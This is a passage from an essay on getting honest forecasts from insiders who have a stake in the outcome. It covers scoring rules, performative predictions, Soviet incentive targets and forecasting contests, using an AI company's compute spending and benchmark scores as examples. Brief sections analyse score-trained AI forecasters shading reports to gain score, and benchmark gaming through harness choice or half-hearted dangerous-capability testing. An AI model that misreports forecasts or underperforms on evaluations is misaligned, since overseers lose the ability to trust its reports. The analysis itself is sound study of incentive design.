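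Boutilier seems too optimistic in suggesting, without working through the details, that a committee could get completely honest reports by choosing partly at random, even if it didn't know the stake exactly. The insider's benefit would then change gradually with their report instead of jumping at a trigger, and Boutilier suggests that a steep enough score could outweigh it. But under any smooth proper score, a tiny misreport barely lowers the insider's expected score, while a gradual decision lets them benefit from even a tiny misreport, as the 0.6-point misreport above illustrates.

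Wüthrich, York and Parkes, in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, make the same observation and prove a general version. They imagine a city that asks climate scientists for the chance of a hurricane and invests in flood barriers accordingly. Some of the scientists have ties to construction companies, and others own property that the barriers would devalue. If the investment responds to the experts' beliefs at all, no payment scheme with a limited budget can guarantee the decision that honest reports would have produced. When the investment is proportional to the experts' average probability, the error can be at least roughly

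(γ/β) × ℓ²/n,

where γ is the total size of the outside stakes, β is the budget for payments, ℓ is how strongly the investment responds to the forecast, and n is the number of experts. Doubling the budget halves the error, while making the decision half as responsive cuts it to a quarter.

Wüthrich and his co-authors also give a scheme that comes close to this limit by concentrating payments where the decision is most sensitive to the reports, as the bet at 20% does. If the stake comes instead from a third party that bribes experts to shade their reports, they find that a large enough budget for the scheme can prevent bribery completely by making it unprofitable. This result doesn't help with an employee whose own team needs the money, because there is no briber to discourage.

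### Forecasts about options nobody chooses

Committees often want a forecast for each option but can check only the forecast for the option they choose. Suppose the company must either build its own data centres or rent capacity, and asks the insider how likely each plan is to deliver on time. The insider believes building has a 50% chance and renting has a 10% chance. The committee will choose the plan with the higher reported chance, and the elicitor will apply a Brier score to the forecast for that plan.

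The score now gives even an insider with no preference between the plans a reason to lie in favour of the one that is almost sure to fail. If they answer honestly, the committee builds, and they expect to lose $250 because an outcome with a 50% chance is hard to predict. If they claim that building has only a 5% chance, the committee rents, and they expect to lose $90. Their forecast for renting is honest, and their false forecast for building is never tested because the committee doesn't build.

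Othman and Sandholm were the first to analyse this problem formally. *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (Chen and Kash, 2011) describes their solution, which amounts to adding a fixed bonus if the chosen plan succeeds. With a bonus of $1,000, the insider can expect $250 more than the fee if the company builds and $10 more if it rents. In general, a plan with success probability p earns an honest insider an average of $1,000 × p² on top of the fee, so the insider wants the committee to choose the plan most likely to succeed.

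The insider still has no reason to be honest about the rejected plan. As long as the committee builds, they earn the same whether they put renting at 0% or 49%. Othman and Sandholm proved that no score can fix this if the committee always follows a fixed rule. A dishonest forecast for renting may not matter if the committee only wants to pick the better plan, but it matters a lot if building later falls through and somebody looks up that forecast.

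Chen and Kash show that random choice can fix it. If every plan has some chance of selection whatever the insider reports, a strictly proper score exists. One way to construct it is to divide the loss by the probability of the plan that was chosen. Write φ for each plan's probability of selection and L for the insider's expected loss on the forecast for that plan. The expected deduction is then

φ₁ × kL₁/φ₁ + φ₂ × kL₂/φ₂ = kL₁ + kL₂.

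The selection probabilities cancel out, so the insider expects the same deduction as if the company tried both plans and the elicitor scored both forecasts. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, point out that forecasters don't need to know these probabilities, as long as they trust that none is zero. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) also finds that choosing at random adds incentives for honesty about options not taken.

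The lottery means the company must sometimes choose the worse plan. If it rents 1% of the time and on-time capacity is worth $5bn, the lottery costs $20m on average, far more than any payment discussed so far. The payments also become uneven. In 99 cases out of 100, the insider pays nothing for their forecast about renting. In the remaining case, they lose $1,000 if renting fails, as expected, and $81,000 if it succeeds. Lowering the chance of renting saves the company money but raises the $81,000 loss. At one chance in a thousand, it would be $810,000, and few employees would be risk-neutral about such a gamble.

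The insider also has to believe that the committee would obey the lottery. If the lottery picked a plan with a 10% forecast over one with a 50% forecast, the committee would be under great pressure to draw again. If the insider expects it to, the forecast for the rejected plan is no more reliable than it would be without a lottery. Random choice is far more practical for small, repeated decisions, such as which of several dozen research proposals get extra compute. Deciding one in twenty of those by lot would do little harm, and the results would also show how the less promising proposals turned out.

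Chen and Kash assume that the insider cares about the decision only because it affects the score. An insider whose team would run the new data centres violates that assumption and would need compensation as well.

### Inflated forecasts in practice

Companies that buy from each other have long dealt with this kind of forecast. A chipmaker tells its supplier months ahead how many new production machines it expects to order. Cohen, Ho and colleagues (2003), in *Measuring Imputed Cost in the Semiconductor Equipment Supply Chain*, followed one large chipmaker and one of the biggest equipment suppliers. Every quarter, the chipmaker updated its forecast of purchases for the next seven quarters. Forecasting too few machines could leave a factory short of equipment, but forecasting too many cost the chipmaker nothing directly, because the supplier bore the risk of building machines that nobody bought.

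The chipmaker cancelled 43 of its 143 forecast orders and changed the delivery date of another 76, so only 24 went through as first announced. On average it forecast more purchases than it made. The supplier responded by largely ignoring the forecasts and starting work late. Cohen and colleagues estimated from this behaviour that the supplier treated a cancellation as about twice as costly as a delay, and storing a finished machine as about three times as costly as a delay. The chipmaker needed its machines quickly, so it may have hurt itself by inflating its forecasts.

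This fits the theory for an insider who has a steady stake in the decision and isn't scored on accuracy, but it doesn't prove that anyone misreported. The purchases ran from 1999 to the end of 2001, and demand for chips fell sharply during that time, so an honest forecast made in 2000 could easily have ended in a cancellation. The chipmaker may also have been giving the supplier a high quantile of what the factory might need, which makes sense if a missing machine costs much more than a surplus one. A company that does this will cancel often without having lied. Cohen and colleagues mention a similar puzzle at Boeing, whose suppliers distrusted its forecast of strong growth in 1997. The Asian financial crisis made their doubts look justified a year later, but that is little evidence of whether Boeing believed its own forecast.

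In a laboratory, the experimenter knows what the forecaster knew. *Trust in Forecast Information Sharing* (Özer, Zheng and Chen, 2011) had participants play a manufacturer and a supplier. The manufacturer learned roughly how large demand would be and sent the supplier a forecast, with no penalty for sending a false one. The supplier then decided how much capacity to build. Because the manufacturer always benefits from more capacity, standard theory predicts that its forecasts will carry no information and that the supplier will ignore them.

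Even in the version of the experiment with the weakest effect, which had only eight participants, the forecast rose by an average of 0.65 units for each extra unit of demand the manufacturer expected, and capacity rose by 0.63 units for each extra unit in the forecast. Leider, Keppler and colleagues (2023), in *Replication Report for “Trust in Forecast Information Sharing”*, repeated this version with 46 participants at Cornell and 44 at Michigan. The forecast slopes were 0.72 at Cornell and 0.75 at Michigan, and the capacity slopes were 0.61 and 0.59.

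The lines Leider and colleagues fitted to their data also show how much people exaggerated. The manufacturer could see one part of demand, which was equally likely to be anything from 100 to 400 units. When it was 250, the average forecast was about 287 at Cornell and 276 at Michigan, an exaggeration of 10–15%. Suppliers discounted these forecasts and built about 222 and 212 units. With each unit of capacity costing 60 and selling for 75, a supplier who knew the true figure would have done best to build 205. On average, the discount therefore came close to correcting the exaggeration.

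It worked much less well at the extremes. When visible demand was 400, suppliers built about 280 units, although 355 would have been best. When it was 100, they built about 150 instead of 55. Manufacturers with weak demand exaggerated most, perhaps because those with strong demand could not exaggerate much without reporting more than 400, which the supplier would have known was impossible. An elicitor who cuts every insider's forecast by a fixed percentage would have the same problem, since the insiders with the most to hide may also be exaggerating the most.

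Reputation can't explain why the manufacturers were as honest as they were, because the game paired people anonymously and at random in each round. Some may have disliked lying, and others may not have worked out that exaggeration paid. The stakes were also small, with payments in the replication designed to average about $41.50. Nobody earned anything for accuracy, so the experiment can't show how a proper score would have changed the reports. It does suggest that forecasts from people with a stake in the decision still contain a good deal of information, even without a score.

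The stakes are far higher at the US Federal Reserve, whose interest-rate committee includes the presidents of 12 regional banks. All 12 submit economic forecasts, but only five vote at any time. Peter Tillmann's *Strategic Forecasting on the FOMC* (2011) found that non-voters who favoured tighter policy tended to forecast higher inflation than the consensus, while those who favoured looser policy tended to forecast lower inflation. Tillmann concluded that non-voters were using their forecasts to influence a decision they couldn't vote on.

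The link between forecasts and preferences proves little by itself, because anyone who sincerely expects high inflation will want higher interest rates. The contrast between voters and non-voters is better evidence, since most of the presidents' votes rotate on a fixed schedule regardless of their beliefs. But the Federal Reserve's governors always vote, so the non-voters are all regional presidents, who have their own staff and may put more weight on conditions in their own districts. Voters may also stay close to the consensus for reasons such as wanting to support the chair. Comparing the same president's forecasts in years with and without a vote would remove the differences between governors and presidents, but not the voters' reasons for staying close to the consensus.

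## When the insider can change the outcome

An insider who signs a company's purchase orders can make their own forecast come true, while a Federal Reserve bank president without a vote can only hope that a forecast will sway the committee. In the running example, an insider who reports an honest median and doesn't change spending expects to lose $5,000 under the quantile score. If they control spending completely, they can forecast $60bn, spend $60bn and lose nothing.

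Naming $45bn or $75bn would work just as well, so the insider will pick whichever figure is easiest to hit. The report would still be truthful, because once the insider has decided to spend $45bn, every quantile of their belief is $45bn. But an elicitor who wanted to know how much computing power the company needs would learn only how much one employee chose to buy.

Few employees have that much control, but a little is enough to cause waste. Suppose the insider can shift up to $5bn of purchases into or out of the year. After reporting $60bn, they can make spending match the report exactly a quarter of the time, and their expected loss falls from $5,000 to about $2,810. If spending is heading for $55bn, the insider can save $2,500 by moving $5bn of payments from January to December. At an interest rate of 5% a year, paying a month early costs the company about $21m.

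An insider can also change the outcome through the report itself, if the elicitor publishes it and other people react. Suppliers who read that a company will probably spend heavily may build more capacity, which makes heavy spending easier. Keeping the report sealed until the end of the year prevents such reactions, but it doesn't stop an insider from changing the purchases directly.

### When publication moves the outcome

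A forecast is performative if making it changes the probability of the event it describes. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) studied forecasters who care only about their score but know that their report will change the event's probability. They count a reported probability r as honest if f(r) = r, where f(r) is the probability the forecaster gives the event once r is public. An honest report is therefore a fixed point of f, meaning the forecaster still believes it after publication.

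Suppose the elicitor publishes the insider's probability that spending will exceed $70bn. Publishing 25% leaves the insider's belief at 25%, and each percentage point added to the published figure raises the true chance by s points, where s is the strength of the influence. The Brier score, at $1,000 per unit of loss, gives these results.

| Influence, s | Best report | Belief after publication | Gain over reporting 25% |
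|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | $0 |
| 0.1 | 21.9% | 24.7% | $0.78 |
| 0.2 | 16.7% | 23.3% | $4.17 |
| 0.3 | 6.3% | 19.4% | $14.06 |
| 0.4 | 0% | 15% | $37.50 |

The insider reports too low because a lower report makes high spending less likely, and an event with a 15% chance is easier to predict than one with a 25% chance. If they believed the chance was 75%, they would report too high for the same reason. The gains are small enough that many people wouldn't bother to misreport. Oesterheld and colleagues were also thinking of AI systems trained to maximize a score, and training can reward small gains repeatedly.

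They prove a general limit on the gap between the report and the later belief. Let H(p) be the expected score, with higher being better, of someone who honestly reports p when nobody reacts. For a yes-or-no question, the gap is at most

s × |H′(r)| / H″(r).

H′ measures how much the forecaster gains from a more predictable outcome, and H″ measures how sharply the score penalizes small misreports. For the Brier score, their ratio is the distance between r and 50%, so with an influence of 0.2 the gap cannot exceed ten percentage points. In the table it is 6.7 points, which is 0.2 times the distance from 16.7% to 50%.

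Oesterheld and colleagues show that the incentive to misreport is widespread. If the influence varies smoothly and at random, the best report is almost never a fixed point, except possibly when it gives some outcome a probability of zero. They also simulated 948 random influences on forecasts over five outcomes. The average gap, measured as the straight-line distance between the two sets of probabilities, was 0.10, like moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another. Judging by the line they fitted to the results, the average influence was about 0.56. A published staff survey would usually have far less influence.

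When a forecast is published, more than one answer can also be honest. In an example from the same paper, a newspaper forecasts whether savers will rush to withdraw their money from a bank, and readers react to the forecast. Predictions of 10%, 60% and 90% would all prove correct. Under the Brier score, 10% and 90% have better expected scores than 60% because they leave less uncertainty. They score equally well, although the bank is probably safe in one case and probably doomed in the other. But the example's formula implies that the forecaster would score best by reporting a 100% chance of a run, which raises the true chance to about 95%.

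### Changing the score, or hiding the report

Choosing a score for which H′ is always small compared with H″ tightens the limit on the gap. An exponential function has this property, and Oesterheld and colleagues use one to bring the best report on a yes-or-no question as close as the elicitor likes to the forecaster's later belief. However, this makes the stakes very uneven. To keep the gap to one percentage point when the influence is 0.2, a misreport that costs the insider $1 when the true chance is 25% must cost about $22,000 when it is 75%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the stakes vary enormously under every score that limits the gap this tightly.

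With three or more outcomes, even that isn't possible. For any strength of influence, there is a level of inaccuracy that no proper score can rule out, and for weak influences this level grows at least in proportion to the influence. This applies to every question with three or more bins, however the elicitor weights the boundaries. Splitting the range into yes-or-no questions and using an exponential score for each doesn't help, because the sum of those scores is also a proper score for the bins. The insider can misreport the chance of exceeding $50bn to make the answer at $70bn more predictable. A full spending curve gives the insider even more such opportunities, so an elicitor has little reason to hope that the CRPS or any other continuous score would do better.

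How much this matters for a forecast of an amount depends on how the reaction changes the uncertainty. Suppose each $1bn added to the published median raises the whole range of possible spending by $200m but leaves it $40bn wide. The insider can move the outcome but can't make it more predictable, so under the quantile score they still report $60bn. If the range instead widens in proportion to its midpoint, lower spending is easier to forecast, so the insider reports $59.0bn, even though their median will be $59.8bn once that figure is published.

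The simplest remedy is not to publish the forecast. If it has to be public, the elicitor could ask what would happen if nobody read it, an idea researchers have explored for AI forecasters. To score the answer, the elicitor could keep a random tenth of the reports sealed, pay only for those, and multiply k by ten to preserve the incentive. Readers then never affect an outcome that counts towards the payment.

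Another option is to publish a figure, ask for a new forecast that takes it into account, publish that, and repeat. If the influence is 0.2 and the first figure is 40%, the honest answers are 28%, 25.6% and 25.1%, which quickly approach 25%. Oesterheld and colleagues show that AI training procedures based on the same principle can settle on fixed points. A human insider would have to ignore how each answer affects the next round, which is hard to expect when their pay depends on that effect.

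*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) proposes auditing forecasters and fining them for misreporting. It covers forecasts that pull the outcome towards them, as in the table, and forecasts that push it away. For example, if a forecaster says a candidate is almost certain to win, some of the candidate's supporters may stay at home. When a forecast pushes the outcome away, the report that pays best is too close to 50% instead of too extreme. Under a strictly proper score, fines reduce both distortions but never remove them completely. Suppose the fine is $10,000 and the chance of discovery is the square of the misreport's size, so that a misreport of ten percentage points has a 1% chance of discovery. The insider who would otherwise report 16.7% instead of 25% then reports 24.5%.

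Chan therefore drops the score and pays a flat fee, minus the fine. The insider then does best by reporting exactly 25%, since only the fine depends on their report. But a flat fee gives them no reason to research the question, and the auditor needs a way to tell what an honest forecast would have been. Inside a company, old spreadsheets and messages may be enough for that.

### Paying for output as well as accuracy

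None of these remedies stops an insider from spending exactly what they forecast. To prevent this, the elicitor has to change what the insider gains from the outcome itself. Soviet planners faced this problem with factory managers, who knew far more than the planners about what their factories could produce. Managers earned bonuses for meeting output targets, so they argued for low ones. A reform that began in 1971 let them choose their own targets and paid them more for choosing higher ones.

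*The new Soviet incentive model* (Weitzman, 1976) sets out the formula. The planners announce a provisional target, a bonus for meeting it, and three rates. The manager can then choose a different target. The bonus rises by β dollars for each unit added to the target and by α for each unit produced above the chosen target, but falls by γ for each unit of shortfall. Because the rates must satisfy 0 < α < β < γ, an extra unit of output earns the manager more if the target included it, but adding a unit to the target and then failing to produce it lowers the bonus overall.

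The table applies the scheme to the running example, as if spending were the company's output. The rates per $1bn are α = $500, β = $1,000 and γ = $3,000, and the figures leave out the fixed part of the bonus.

| Chosen target | Spending is $44bn | Spending is $60bn | Spending is $70bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| $44bn | $44,000 | $52,000 | $57,000 |
| $60bn | $12,000 | $60,000 | $65,000 |
| $70bn | −$8,000 | $40,000 | $70,000 |

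For any given level of spending, the insider earns the most if they chose that level as their target. Whatever the target, they also earn more when spending is higher, so they never gain by stopping once they reach it. An insider who knows they can reach $70bn therefore has no reason to set a target of $44bn.

The scheme contains a quantile score. Write q for the target and y for the outcome. Apart from a fixed amount, the bonus is

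βy − (β − α)(y − q) if y is above q, and
βy − (γ − β)(q − y) if y is at or below q.

This is β times output, minus (γ − α) times the quantile score at the level

τ = (β − α)/(γ − α).

The target affects only the quantile score, so a risk-neutral manager who can't influence output chooses their τ quantile. With these rates, τ is 500/2,500, or 20%, and the insider in the running example chooses $48bn, a target they have an 80% chance of reaching. Soviet rules required α to be at least 30% below β and γ at least 30% above it. If both margins were exactly 30%, the manager would choose the median. Weitzman notes that cautious managers would choose lower targets.

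He also considers managers who can raise output by working harder. Suppose the insider can add to spending at a personal cost of $1,500 per $1bn. This is cheaper than the $3,000 penalty for falling short, so they always reach the target. They choose the target as if γ were $1,500, which gives τ = 500/1,000 and a target of $60bn. The planners can rely on the target being met, but they can no longer read it as the insider's 20% quantile. To know which quantile it is, they would have to know the insider's personal cost of adding to spending.

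The planners wanted a dependable number. Weitzman argues that they should set β to the value of a unit promised in advance, α to the value of an unexpected extra unit, and γ to the cost of being a unit short. If other factories are waiting for a part, a shortage can stop their production, so γ should be high.

No choice of rates makes the insider indifferent to the outcome. Each extra unit of output earns γ up to the target and α beyond it. The difference, γ − α, plays the same role as k in an ordinary quantile score, so the score rewards accuracy only if the two rates differ, which means they can't both be zero. An ordinary score for the median with k = $1,000 pays the insider $500 for each $1bn of spending up to the report and charges them $500 for each $1bn beyond it. Adding β times output can make both rates positive, but then the insider always wants more output.

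The same method works for a full distribution. Under the CRPS with k = $1,000, an extra $1bn of spending changes the payment by between −$1,000 and $1,000, depending on where spending falls on the reported curve. If the elicitor also pays $1,500 for each $1bn of spending, each extra $1bn raises the total payment by between $500 and $2,500. The honest report stays optimal for someone who can't change the outcome, because the extra payment doesn't depend on what they report.

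### Sales forecasts at IBM Brazil

Companies have a similar problem with salespeople, who know their territories better than head office and can usually sell more by working harder. If the company judges them by the share of a quota they achieve, they forecast the lowest sales they can. In 1978 Gonik described a bonus plan he had introduced at IBM's Brazilian operations. As described in *Salesforce Incentives, Market Information, and Production/Inventory Planning* (Chen, 2005), the plan has the same three rates as the Soviet scheme.

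Gonik reported that the plan worked well, but he had designed it himself. Chen tested the idea in a mathematical model where a salesperson's territory is either strong or weak. The company learns which it is from the forecast and can use that to plan production, but the salesperson works equally hard in both kinds of territory. In Chen's numerical comparisons, the company earned more by offering a choice of two simpler contracts, each with a salary and a commission. A salesperson with a strong territory picks the contract with the higher commission, so the company still learns which kind of territory it is. These contracts let the company accept less effort in weak territories to avoid overpaying people in strong ones. The comparison depends on the model, but it shows that a scheme can produce accurate forecasts and still be an expensive way to motivate people.

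Scheele's *Using the right incentives to improve forecast accuracy* provides some more independent evidence that penalties for forecast errors work on salespeople. It describes a pilot at a global pharmaceutical company and a series of laboratory experiments. In the pilot, rewarding accuracy made salespeople take forecasting more seriously and could improve their forecasts. In the laboratory, penalizing high forecasts more heavily than low ones worked best. The salespeople wanted plenty of stock, which gave them a reason to exaggerate, and the heavier penalty offset it. The Soviet rates in the example also penalize high forecasts more heavily, but for a different reason. A salesperson trying to get a low quota would need a heavier penalty for low forecasts instead.

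### When an honest figure raises next year's target

All this assumes that the insider thinks only about the current year. If planners use this year's figures to set next year's targets, a manager who does well makes their own job harder the next year. Economists call this the ratchet effect, because targets go up easily and rarely come down. *Ratchet Effect*, an encyclopedia article, says that Soviet managers received a bonus of 40% to 60% of monthly salary for meeting the annual plan, and that planners raised the next target without a matching increase in resources.

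The effect depends on which figure the planners use. Suppose each $1bn in the insider's chosen target raises next year's provisional target by $300m. At a β of $1,000, this costs the insider $300 of next year's bonus. The net reward for raising the target by $1bn falls from $1,000 to $700, and the level of the quantile they report falls from 20% to 200/2,500, or 8%. They therefore promise $43.2bn instead of $48bn. If each $1bn raised the provisional target by $500m, they would promise only $40bn, the lowest outcome they consider possible.

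If the planners instead base next year's provisional target on what the insider achieved, the insider has no reason to distort the promise but may hold back output. If half of any increase carries over, an extra $1bn above the target earns the insider $500 now and costs them $500 next year, so they gain nothing from it. If more than half carries over, they do best by stopping at the target.

The 1971 reform reduced this problem by fixing the rates and provisional targets for five years at a time, but Weitzman didn't think it had solved the problem. Performance could still affect the next plan, and it wasn't clear that officials would keep the rates and targets fixed for that long. He also noted scattered reports that some factories had trouble understanding the scheme. Grigoriadis says in lecture slides that the scheme failed in practice because of the ratchet effect, but he gives this only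 one line, so it carries little weight on its own.

The ratchet effect also occurs outside central planning. *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* cites workplace studies going back to 1931 in which employees held back their output. In the experiment reported in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011) found substantial ratchet effects, which nearly disappeared when they introduced labour market competition. An AI researcher with several job offers may therefore worry less than a Soviet manager about the consequences of a good year, but might still prefer not to promise a benchmark result that their team will have to beat next year.

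Jensen (2003) favours pay that rises linearly with results, which gives people no reason to lie about what they can achieve, but also no reason to forecast carefully. Weitzman also considered removing targets, and argued that this would suit only activities that need no coordination. Removing targets is not an option for an elicitor who needs the forecast, but they can promise not to use this year's answer against the insider, and have someone else set next year's target without seeing that answer.

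### Spending and benchmark scores

The Soviet scheme suits quantities that the elicitor wants to be as large as possible, and compute spending isn't one of them. At the rates above, the insider would earn at least $500 for every extra $1bn the company spent, whether or not it needed the chips. Weitzman suggests reversing the sign for costs. A contractor building an experimental reactor, for example, would choose a cost target and earn more by spending less. In the running example, the insider would then report their 80% quantile, $72bn, and gain from every purchase they cancelled, including useful ones. When the elicitor has no reason to want spending higher or lower, it is safer to ask people who know the plans but don't sign the orders.

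Benchmark scores look more promising because companies want their models to do well, but a bonus for higher scores rewards anything that raises them. That includes training a model on problems that resemble the test, which would make the score overstate how good the model is at other work. If researchers are paid only for accuracy, one who forecasts a low score can make it come true by testing the model half-heartedly. That would be especially harmful in a test for dangerous abilities, where the company needs to find out what the model can do but may not want to pay anyone to make it more capable.

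The choice of testing procedure can change a model's score even when nobody changes the model. To run a benchmark, testers need a harness, the software that connects a model to the test and manages the model's inputs and memory. Suppose a model would score 60% with the standard harness that the benchmark's organizers use for every company's models, and 95% with one that its developer designed.

The model is the same in both cases, so the 35-point difference doesn't measure progress. But it would affect the pay of an insider who gave a median of 90% for a question that didn't specify the harness. At $1,000 per unit of loss, the quantile score would cost them $15,000 with the standard harness and $2,500 with the other one. Under the Soviet rates, applied per percentage point, switching to the higher-scoring harness would earn them at least $17,500, whatever target they had chosen.

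If the question specifies the harness, the insider no longer has this choice. They may still decide how to train the model and which version to submit, but if an outside body runs the test, they can't decide how much effort to put into it on the day.

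## Several insiders at once: contests, careers, collusion and internal markets

An elicitor who asks several insiders the same question can pool what they know and see where they disagree. But the insiders may then try to beat their colleagues, avoid looking foolish beside them, or agree on an answer beforehand.

### A prize for the best forecaster

Suppose two insiders report the probability that spending will exceed $70bn, and the one with the lower Brier loss wins a prize. The insider in the running example believes the probability is 25% and expects their colleague to report 15%. If they report honestly, they win only if spending exceeds $70bn, so their chance is 25%. If they report 14% instead, they win if spending is $70bn or less, which raises their chance to 75%.

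If the insider also received the usual Brier payment at $1,000 per unit, reporting 14% would cost them $12.10 on average. Any prize worth more than $24.20 would outweigh that loss. In *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) found that people who care about both their score and their rank should typically exaggerate towards 0% or 100%, which can make forecasters with sound beliefs look overconfident. To correct for this, an elicitor must work out how much each person wants to win.

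Some contestants do these calculations explicitly. Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science contests, runs one each year on a US college basketball tournament. The 2017 winner told Kaggle that he had modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* cites his account and points out that his effort to predict his rivals' entries did not improve his forecasts of the games.

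More questions weaken the incentive to gamble, because luck matters less. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, simulated a contest with five questions about continuous quantities and prizes for the top three. One contestant knew the true distribution for every question, and the 30 others made errors. When the perfect forecaster reported honestly, they won a prize only 13.5% of the time, not much better than a random contestant's 10% chance. Changing the standard deviation of two forecasts by about half its usual size raised this to 17.3%. With more than about ten questions, the perfect forecaster gained much less from distorting any one forecast. A company that asks its staff about compute spending and a few benchmarks will usually ask fewer questions than that.

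### Turning the prize into a lottery

A contest that picks its winner by a fixed rule, with no randomness, cannot always make honesty the single best strategy. Once the outcome and everyone else's reports are settled, each report an insider could make either wins or loses. There are infinitely many possible reports, so some false ones must do exactly as well as the honest one.

*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, by Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, gets round this by drawing the winner at random. With n contestants and losses scaled to run from 0 to 1, each contestant's chance of winning is

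1/n + (1/n) × (the others' average loss − the contestant's own loss).

These chances always add up to 1. An insider can't affect the others' losses, so they maximize their chance of winning by minimizing their own expected loss, which under a proper score means reporting honestly. In the example with two insiders, the insider has a 50.5% chance of winning if they report 25% and a 49.9% chance if they report 14%.

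Those figures also show that an insider in the lottery gains very little by being honest, and that the better forecaster wins barely more than half the time. With ten contestants, even someone who was always right would have at most a 20% chance of winning. If ten insiders compete for $10,000 by reporting whole distributions between $0 and $200bn, moving a distribution up by $4bn costs an insider $1.94 on average, compared with $19 when each insider had a separate lottery for a $10,000 prize. Witkowski and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, no truthful contest between two forecasters on one question picks the better forecaster more reliably than this lottery.

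With many questions, the elicitor can hold a lottery for each one and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The best forecaster's chance of winning the prize then approaches 100% as the number of questions grows, though possibly very slowly. For example, if the true chance is 25% on every question, and one insider always reports 25% while the other always reports 15%, picking the insider with the lower total loss would identify the better forecaster with 90% reliability after about 120 questions. The lotteries would need about 16,000 questions to be as reliable.

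The series also requires that learning the answer to one question would tell an insider nothing about the answers to the others. At an AI company, one large contract could affect spending, data-centre capacity and next year's benchmark scores. Ten questions that all depend on that contract provide little more evidence about who forecasts best than one question would. Drawing one question at random and running the lottery on it alone keeps people honest even when the questions are related, but the best forecaster's chance of winning then stays limited however many questions there are.

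A company that can pay every forecaster doesn't need a lottery. It could instead use the payments that Kilgour and Gerchak (2004) proposed in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, on which Witkowski and colleagues based theirs. The company pays each forecaster according to how their score compares with the others' average. These differences add up to zero across forecasters, so the company knows the total payment in advance.

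### How public platforms have handled it

Sempere and Lawsen found several flaws in the scoring on three public forecasting platforms. The largest was at Good Judgment Open and CSET-Foretell, which ran on the same software. Suppose a question asks whether a model will reach 90% on a benchmark within a year. An insider thinks there is a 10% chance it will in a test two weeks from now, and no chance after that. Under the platforms' rule, the insider's best report for those two weeks would have been 74%.

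The rule averaged a forecaster's daily Brier losses over the time the question was open, and the question closed as soon as the event happened. If the model passed the test, the first two weeks would determine the whole score. If it failed, they would count for only 2/52 of it. The insider could therefore report a high probability in those weeks and lose little if the model failed, which was the more likely outcome. Giving those two weeks a weight of 2/52 whether the model passes or fails makes the rule proper.

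Good Judgment, which runs the first platform, told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew about the problem. It had raised the problem during the US government forecasting tournament that made it well known, but the other participants voted to keep the rule. Good Judgment's in-house platform for professional forecasters uses a proper score.

The public site, Good Judgment Open, seems not to have changed. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, last updated in August 2023, it still multiplies each forecaster's relative score by the share of possible days on which they had a forecast, and closes questions of this kind when the event happens. CSET-Foretell passed to the University of Maryland and then to RAND, which has closed the programme and left only an archive of its questions and rankings.

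Metaculus, the third platform, already handled early closing correctly, but its prizes encouraged gambling. It changed them in March 2024. According to its *Scores FAQ*, a forecaster's score on each question is now the average difference between their logarithmic score and everyone else's. These scores add up to zero, as in Kilgour and Gerchak's scheme. A forecaster's share of the prize money is proportional to the square of their total score, and anyone with a negative total gets nothing.

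Squaring leaves forecasters some reason to gamble. Suppose a forecaster can take a risk that is equally likely to add 25 points to their total or subtract 35. For someone who would otherwise have 100 points, the risk lowers the average squared total from 10,000 to 9,925. For someone with 20 points, it raises the average from 400 to about 1,010, because negative totals count as zero. Metaculus calls the method "essentially proper" when a tournament has enough independent questions, which seems accurate for strong forecasters but less so for people near zero.

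Metaculus could have made prizes proportional to total scores, which would have given forecasters less reason to gamble. Sylvain, in *New Tournament Scoring*, explains that this would have spread the money too thinly to reward the best forecasters. In past tournaments, the old system would have given the winner 41% of the prize money on average, while squaring total scores gives the winner 21%.

Sempere and Lawsen also described problems that remain even if everyone states their true probabilities. If a platform ranks people by their average Brier loss, they can do better by skipping hard questions. Someone with an average of 0.09 has an incentive to skip every question with a true probability between 10% and 90%, even if they know that probability exactly. An employer can prevent this by having everyone answer every question. Forecasters who can see the crowd's forecast can also score well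 by copying it, so Metaculus hides it for the first part of many tournament questions.

Competition also discourages people from sharing what they know. Five of Metaculus's top ten forecasters had commented on 6% or fewer of the questions they answered, and one top-ten forecaster said they commented less after realizing that not sharing was better for them. Forecasters may also stay quiet for other reasons, such as the time it takes to write a comment. But a company has more to lose than a forecasting website if its researchers stop telling each other about test results.

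### Standing out and fitting in

When insiders each name a single figure, a contest rewards them for moving away from each other. Suppose three insiders believe that spending is equally likely to fall anywhere from $40bn to $80bn, and the closest forecast wins. If all three say $60bn, each has a one-third chance of winning. If one says $59.9bn while the others stay at $60bn, that insider wins whenever spending is below $59.95bn, a chance of almost 50%. Moving much further away doesn't help, since a forecast of $40bn would win only 25% of the time.

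When insiders know different things, as they usually do, a contest leads them to put too much weight on their private information. Suppose everyone at the company has heard that spending will be about $60bn, while one insider's own evidence points to $70bn. If the two sources are equally reliable, the honest forecast is $65bn. The insider considers that the most likely outcome, so reporting slightly more barely lowers the chance of being close. But it moves the report further from the $60bn consensus, where more colleagues are competing. In a contest with very many insiders and uncertainty that follows a bell curve, the insider would give their own evidence a weight of 62% instead of 50% and report $66.2bn.

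An insider who wants to look well informed may do the opposite. Suppose their manager will compare the forecast with the outcome to judge how good the insider's private evidence was. The manager assumes the forecast is honest, so would infer from a forecast of $65bn that the evidence pointed to $70bn. But the insider's best guess of the outcome is $65bn, so they want the manager to think their evidence pointed to $65bn. An honest insider with that evidence would forecast $62.5bn, so this insider reports $62.5bn.

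Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2011), in *Forecasters’ Objectives and Strategies*, combine contests and reputation in one model. A manager who understands the reputation motive will stop taking forecasts at face value, and insiders will change their reports in response. The theory predicts that the resulting forecasts will be vague but no longer biased towards the consensus. An insider might say only that spending will be "higher than most people think", which is true but of little use to someone who needs a quantile.

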